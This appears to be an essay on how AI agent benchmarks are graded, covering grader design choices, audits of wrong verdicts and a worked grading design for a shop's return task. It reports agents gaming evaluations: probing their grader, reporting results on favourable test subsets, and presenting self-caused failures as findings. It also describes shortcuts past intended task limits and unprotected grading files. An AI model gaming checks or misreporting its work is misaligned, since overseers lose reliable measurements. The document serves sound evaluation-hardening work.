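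Agents may also try to learn how their grader works. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that METR and Redwood Research found agents doing this in an OpenAI evaluation. An evaluator should therefore keep the grading code, hidden tests and verdicts where the agent can't read or change them, and calculate the score from evidence that the agent can't edit. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, runs the agent and the task environment in separate sandboxes and checks the results independently of the agent.

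There is some evidence that this kind of separation works. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, asked agents to improve published scientific models. In a pilot study, the agents measured their own progress, and in 5 of 12 tasks they gamed the evaluation, for example by reporting results on only a favourable part of the test data. In the main study, the agents had no access to the test data, and a separate evaluator calculated the scores. Auditing agents found no gaming in any run. They probably would have noticed the behaviour seen in the pilot, because auditors from three model families flagged every known case of cheating from that study. However, the researchers had also repaired the tasks between the two studies, so the separation may not fully explain the improvement.

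## Choosing what to grade, against what, and with which grader

Anyone who designs an evaluation of an agent has six decisions to make:

| Decision | Main options |
|---|---|
| What to grade | The answer, the code, the final state, the path, or the cost of the run |
| What to grade it against | A reference solution, conditions on the result, rules for the path, a rubric, or nothing but the task |
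| How to compare the two | Exactly, after normalising, by running the code, or by asking a model or a person |
| What gets a verdict | A step, a checkpoint, a run, or a set of runs |
| Where the agent works | A fixed copy, a simulation, or live services |
| How verdicts combine | All must pass, a weighted average, or some checks with a veto |

The decisions are largely independent. For example, a designer who grades the final state can compare it with a replayed reference, as τ-bench does, or with written conditions, as AppWorld does. Keeping the decisions separate makes a wrong grade easier to fix. If a grader rejects "NYC" because its reference contains "New York", only the comparison has to change.

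### Six benchmarks and the gaps between them

The table below places six well-known benchmarks on this map. OSWorld tests agents on a virtual desktop, and LiveMCPBench gives them tools from many Model Context Protocol servers.

| Benchmark | What it grades | Against what | How it compares | Where the agent works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Code | Developers' tests | Runs the code | Fixed copy of a project |
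| Berkeley leaderboard | Tool calls, plus the state in longer tasks | Reference calls with accepted values | Normalised match | Simulated tools |
| τ²-bench | Final state and messages | Replayed reference calls or written conditions | Exact match or a program's checks | Simulated company and customer |
| WebArena | Answer or final state | Reference answers and written conditions | Text match, program or model judge | Copies of websites |
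| OSWorld | Final state | Written conditions | Program that inspects files and settings | Virtual desktop with some live websites |
| LiveMCPBench | Path and final answer | Rubric that a model writes anew each time | Model judge | Real tool servers |

All six grade whole runs, and none of the grades depends on cost. Two agents with the same score can use very different amounts of resources. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran models from several benchmarks in one shared agent harness. On a set of web shopping tasks, the old models GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B scored 56.5 and 54.9 percent, but Llama took five times as many steps and read about fifteen times as much text. Publishing the cost next to the score is usually better than combining the two, because nobody knows what price to put on a failure such as a failed refund.

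None of the six uses a program to check the path against written rules either. BABA-Bench does, and it found broken rules in more than a quarter of the successful runs. This combination is probably rare because someone has to write rules for every new domain, whereas a reference solution often already exists.

In the newer Senior SWE-Bench, as Snorkel AI describes it, experts write a recipe for testing a feature, and an agent turns the recipe into test scripts adapted to each solution. This could prevent correct code from failing because it uses an unexpected function name. But it also means that different solutions are graded with different tests, and it would be hard to notice if the script for one of them were too lenient.

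Checks on single steps are more common inside companies than in public benchmarks. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give the example of a test that asks an agent about the weather and checks only that it called the search tool. A lower score on such a test points to a cause, unlike a two-point drop on a big benchmark. Mullen and Gunderman recommend strict checks only for simple tasks with one good solution, and outcome checks for anything more complex.

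The rule for combining verdicts can decide who wins. A leaderboard by Snorkel AI for a benchmark of code quality counts solved checkpoints in three ways, labelled strict, iso and core:

| Model | Strict | Iso | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.29% | 32.14% | 70.92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.33% | 31.63% | 69.39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.29% | 29.59% | 73.98% |

Each of the three models ranks first under one of the rules. The gaps between the models are small (one checkpoint out of 196 separates the first two under the iso rule), but changing the rule changes a model's score by more than 50 points.

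### An audit of four tool-calling benchmarks

In July 2026, Vaghasiya and colleagues measured how often four of these designs give the wrong verdict. Their three experts disagreed with 92 of the 496 official verdicts, or 18.5 percent:

| Benchmark | Grader | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | Database comparison and text assertions | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge that checks the answer for expected claims | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
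| Berkeley leaderboard, version 4 | Syntax tree and simulator state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

One program made the fewest errors, followed by a model judge, the other program, and the other model judge. Whether the grader was a program or a model therefore doesn't explain the order.

The percentages are rough. Only one agent ran on each benchmark, so the audit can't show whether the errors change any ranking. The 89 hours of review average 10.8 minutes per run, so if all three experts read every run, each spent less than four minutes on it on average. Disagreements went to adjudication, but Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many there were.

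Individual cases show which decision went wrong. On one τ²-bench task, a traveller wants to cancel two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The two remaining reservations cost $402 and $306, and the agent answered $708. The database and all five expected calls were correct, but the run failed because the agent's message didn't contain "1628", a total that includes the reservations the traveller wanted to cancel. (The audit lists this task under retail, although it is about flights.) Vaghasiya and colleagues blame both the wrong reference total and the exact-string check. The wrong total matters more, since a model judge with the same reference would probably have failed the agent too.

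In a false pass from the same benchmark, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything. The run passed because the target database was also unchanged, which means the reference solution made no returns either. It is unclear from the published description whether the answer key is wrong or the transfer was the right response and the experts were mistaken.

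The auditors looked more closely at 50 multi-turn tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard. The benchmark failed 25 of the runs, 20 of them because the simulator's state didn't match the reference. In some of those runs, the agent had left out a required action. In others, the result differed from the reference only in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request, or the harness stopped the run before the agent could make a correction.

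Another problem with LiveMCPBench is that its scores vary widely between runs of the same setup. Across 23 runs, Vaghasiya and colleagues got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 percent (55 to 73 of the 95 tasks), with a mean of 69.4 percent and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the grader behave differently each time. For every run, a model writes new criteria from the task description, and GPT-4.1 mini judges the run against them. The benchmark also contains steps written by people, but the grader uses them only when the model fails to produce criteria.

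These were complete reruns, so they don't show how much of the variation came from the judge. If each task independently had a 69.4 percent chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. It should be even lower, because agents solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The observed 5.4 points therefore hint that something, such as a tool server outage, raised or lowered scores across whole runs, although 23 runs are too few to be sure. Regrading the same recorded runs, first with fixed criteria and then with new ones, would isolate the judge's share.

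### State checks that a judge cannot overrule

As a remedy, Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark of their own, Tool-Veritas. After each turn, a program checks facts about the environment, such as whether a file exists or a calendar contains the new event. A model judge assesses only what a program can't, such as whether a confirmation was clear, and only if all the required facts hold. With state checks g₁ to gₘ and the judge's verdict q, each 0 or 1, the grade is

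g(x) = g₁(x) × … × gₘ(x) × q(x)

The judge can turn a pass into a fail, but it can't pass a run in which the refund is missing, whatever the agent's closing message says. An agent whose call fails gets a limited chance to correct it, and the benchmark records successes after a correction separately.

Six models attempted 70 tasks, and experts agreed with 401 of the 420 verdicts, or 95.5 percent. All 19 disagreements were false fails. This is a good result, but several things limit what it says about the design:

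- The experts accepted 365 of the 420 runs, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them 87 percent of the time.
- Only 55 runs were bad. With no false passes among 55, the true rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.
- The state checks passed 348 runs and the complete grader passed 346, so the judge rejected only two. The experiment hardly tested the judge.
- Vaghasiya and colleagues were assessing their own design on their own tasks. They acknowledge that the different tasks and models rule out a controlled comparison with the four audited benchmarks.

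The false fails also fell unevenly on the models:

| Model | Passed by Tool-Veritas, of 70 | Passed by the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66 | 66 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 62 | 66 |
| GLM-5 | 62 | 64 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 58 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 41 |

Tool-Veritas puts Sonnet eight tasks ahead of GPT-4o mini, but the experts put it only two ahead. Even when a grader is right 95 percent of the time, its errors can therefore account for most of the measured gap between two models.

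Giving the state check a veto over the judge still seems right to me for any task with a real effect. Letting the judge overrule a correct check adds nothing, and someone should repair a check that is wrong.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues wrote a checklist that developers can use to find such faults before they publish a benchmark. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, on earlier reports of faults and on their own experience. It has three parts:

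- **Task validity.** Developers should fix the versions of all tools, clean the environment between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and write a program that solves each task automatically. They should also investigate odd results, such as agents that fail easy tasks and pass hard ones.
- **Outcome validity.** These items depend on the grader. A text match should accept equivalent wording but not an answer that lists every possibility. A state comparison should accept every correct final state and also cover things that the agent should have left alone. Anyone who uses a model judge should have evidence that it is accurate, consistent and hard to manipulate.
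- **Reporting.** Developers should publish the tasks and the grading code, estimate how much the known flaws affect scores, give the statistical uncertainty, and include baselines such as an agent that does nothing.

Besides the problems with validity, all ten assessed benchmarks had gaps in reporting, and eight had design weaknesses that their developers didn't acknowledge. Some of the errors were large. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics chips, ran the programs on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

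OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated performance. Websites had changed since its release, which broke the grading of 13 of its 46 browser tasks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on those 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28 percent of 46, the estimate is correct only if the agent actually completed all 13 broken tasks.

They also tried the checklist on CVE-Bench, a benchmark then still in development that tests whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a certain command in the database's log without checking that the database had executed it. This alone inflated scores by 32.5 points. They found a second fault because agents kept passing one kind of attack in trial runs. The agents could reach the target server by a shortcut, and closing it lowered success rates by another 10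 points.

A checklist can't show how serious a flaw is. Zhu, Jin and colleagues give one point for each item a benchmark satisfies, so a benchmark loses as much for an undocumented software version as for an answer key that agents can access. On SWE-Lancer, poor protection of the grading files alone could let an agent get a perfect score without doing any work.

Outsiders also need enough information to go through such a list. Epoch AI reviews benchmarks too, and of the eight it looked at in October, it labeled one "Verified" and three "Flawed" (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It couldn't reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published.

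### Testing the grader before using it

A grader is a piece of software, and its developer can test it on runs whose correct verdict is known. For the invented shop, where V verifies the customer, O opens the order, R returns the item and M sends the confirmation, a first set of test runs could look like this:

| Test run | What it represents | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| V O R M | The reference solution | pass |
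| No calls | An agent that does nothing | fail |
| V O M | The agent confirms a return that it never made | fail |
| V O R′ M | The agent returns the wrong item | fail |
| R V R M | The agent refunds, verifies, and calls the return tool again | fail |
| V O R M, with V for another customer | The agent verifies the wrong person | fail |
| V R O M | The agent looks at the order only after the return | pass |
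| V R M | The agent never opens the order | pass |

If the reference solution fails, either the task is impossible or the grader is broken, so Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task. If the empty run passes, the grader rewards doing nothing, as in the airline tasks of τ-bench. When the agent should refuse, the grader therefore also has to require that it give the customer an explanation.

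The known wrong runs check for false passes. They work best when each contains a single plausible mistake, like the subtly wrong patches SWE-ABS used to strengthen its tests. The alternative correct runs check for false fails. Developers are more likely to forget these, because the person who wrote the reference already has one solution in mind. An easy way to get another solution is to ask a colleague to solve the task without seeing the reference.

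Passing these tests doesn't mean much if there are only a few of them. A grader that rejects all of 20 wrong runs could still miss about 14 percent of such runs. The constructed runs also contain only the mistakes that someone thought of, so the developer has to read real runs too. Anthropic doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts, and it suggests asking whether each failure seems fair. The reader should also check some of the passes, since nobody has a reason to complain about a false pass.

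Some faults lie in the task, not the grader. Anthropic's standard is that two domain experts should independently reach the same verdict on a run. Anthropic found tasks in Terminal-Bench that ask for a script without naming the file path where the tests look for it, and improving the comparison would not make such tasks fair.

A model judge needs the same tests. Anthropic also advises letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, and using a separate judge to grade each quality, such as tone or accuracy.

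### What changed on CORE-Bench

Some faults in a benchmark appear only after its release, when agents become good enough to run into them. CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data behind a published scientific paper. The agent has to install the software, run it and answer questions about the results.

Its developers at Princeton had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95 percent prediction interval. With three runs, the usual formula gives a generous interval of about five standard deviations on either side of the mean. But some programs produced exactly the same number all three times, so the standard deviation was zero and the interval shrank to a single point. An agent then failed if its answer differed in a distant decimal place.

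Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 42 to 95 percent on this benchmark has become a standard example of bad grading. Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the two causes:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| Original setup, with the benchmark's own CORE-Agent harness | 42% |
| Claude Code as the harness, same grading | 78% |
| Eight answers regraded by hand, one impossible task removed | 95% |

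The harness therefore accounts for about 36 of the 53 points and the grading for 17. The removed task needed a dataset that was no longer online.

Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44 to 62 percent with Claude Code, but Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points higher with CORE-Agent. Kapoor isn't sure why, and suggests that the newer Claude models may be tuned to work with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions hinder them. The shared harness in *UniACE* reversed the ranking of two models on the retail tasks of τ-bench. GPT-4o had scored 61.2 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 20.0 percent, but in the new harness GPT-4o scored 28.7 percent and GPT-3.5-Turbo 55.7 percent. Using one harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions may suit some models better than others.

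When the developers built CORE-Bench, the best agents scored about 20 percent, and few got far enough to reach the faulty parts of the grader. Opus 4.5 often used correct methods that nobody had anticipated. Kapoor concludes that automatic grading was good enough for roughly the first 80 percent of the benchmark and that people had to check the rest.

Correcting grades by hand makes scores harder to compare, however. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives a corrected score, 95 percent, only for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code. Sonnet 4.5's 62 percent comes from the automatic grader and may reflect the same grading errors, so the gap between the two scores is probably too large. The corrections also cover only answers that the grader had rejected, so they could only raise the score.

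### Grading real work by hand

For some work, neither a reference answer nor a grading program is much use. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and graded the results against the rubric it would use for an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65 percent of the rubric on average.

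People caught mistakes that would be hard to specify in advance. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A program that checked only for a finished experiment and a written result would have passed this work.

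*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on six models in November. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results. The two evaluations measure different things, so the index isn't necessarily wrong, but leading it doesn't mean a model can do this sort of work on its own.

The score again depends on how the verdicts are combined. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back the work on every October task, so if every rubric item had to pass, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra would both score zero instead of 65 percent. Averaging gives credit for partly acceptable work, but the result is easy to misread. Hong and colleagues point out that 65 percent doesn't mean a model is 65 percent of the way to doing the job, since it may have met the easier items. The October round also had only 11 tasks, so one or two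 can move the average noticeably. Epoch AI had also removed a task on making simple charts because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time. Removing such tasks is a sensible way to find out what remains difficult, but it keeps the scores low however much the models improve.

### A design for the return

The shop can now choose a way of grading its returns. It knows exactly what a correct return looks like, controls its own database and has one firm rule, so it can leave most of the work to a program:

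- **Final state.** The right item is marked as returned, one refund goes to the right card, the customer has exactly one confirmation email, and nothing else has changed apart from timestamps and other exempted fields.
- **Path.** A successful identity check of the same customer comes before any return. No other item is returned at any point, and the email comes after the return. The order of all other calls is free.
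- **Email.** A model judge compares the text with the order record. If it finds a false statement or answers "Unknown", a person decides.
- **Combination.** Every check has to pass, and neither the judge nor the person reading the email can rescue a run that failed a check by the program.
- **Environment and unit.** Each trial starts with a fresh copy of the simulated shop, which logs the calls inside scripts. Each task gets eight trials, and the shop publishes the average success rate, the share of tasks that succeeded all eight times, and the cost.

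The tasks should also include customers who fail the identity check. For these tasks, the correct result is an unchanged order and a message that explains why. An agent that processes every return will fail them, and so will an agent that sends no message.

If the emails are accurate, the five runs come out like this:

| Run | Final state | Path | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: V O R M | correct | correct | pass |
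| B: O V R M | correct | correct | pass |
| C: O R V M | correct | refund before the identity check | fail |
| D: V O R′ U R M | correct | return of the wrong item | fail |
| E: one script | correct | correct | pass |

C fails even though the check came back clean, because the agent didn't know that when it sent the money.

D is the debatable case. The agent noticed and repaired its mistake, as a shop would want an employee to do. But R′ started a refund, and U may not undo everything that followed, so D should fail. It would deserve to pass if the return tool only prepared a draft for the agent to confirm. The shop should label the failure as a recovered error so that its developers can tell it apart from a run that leaves the wrong item returned.

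E passes as a single run. If the shop wants to keep the script, the shop should first test it with a customer who fails the identity check, because a script that calls V and ignores the result would also pass this run but would refund that customer.
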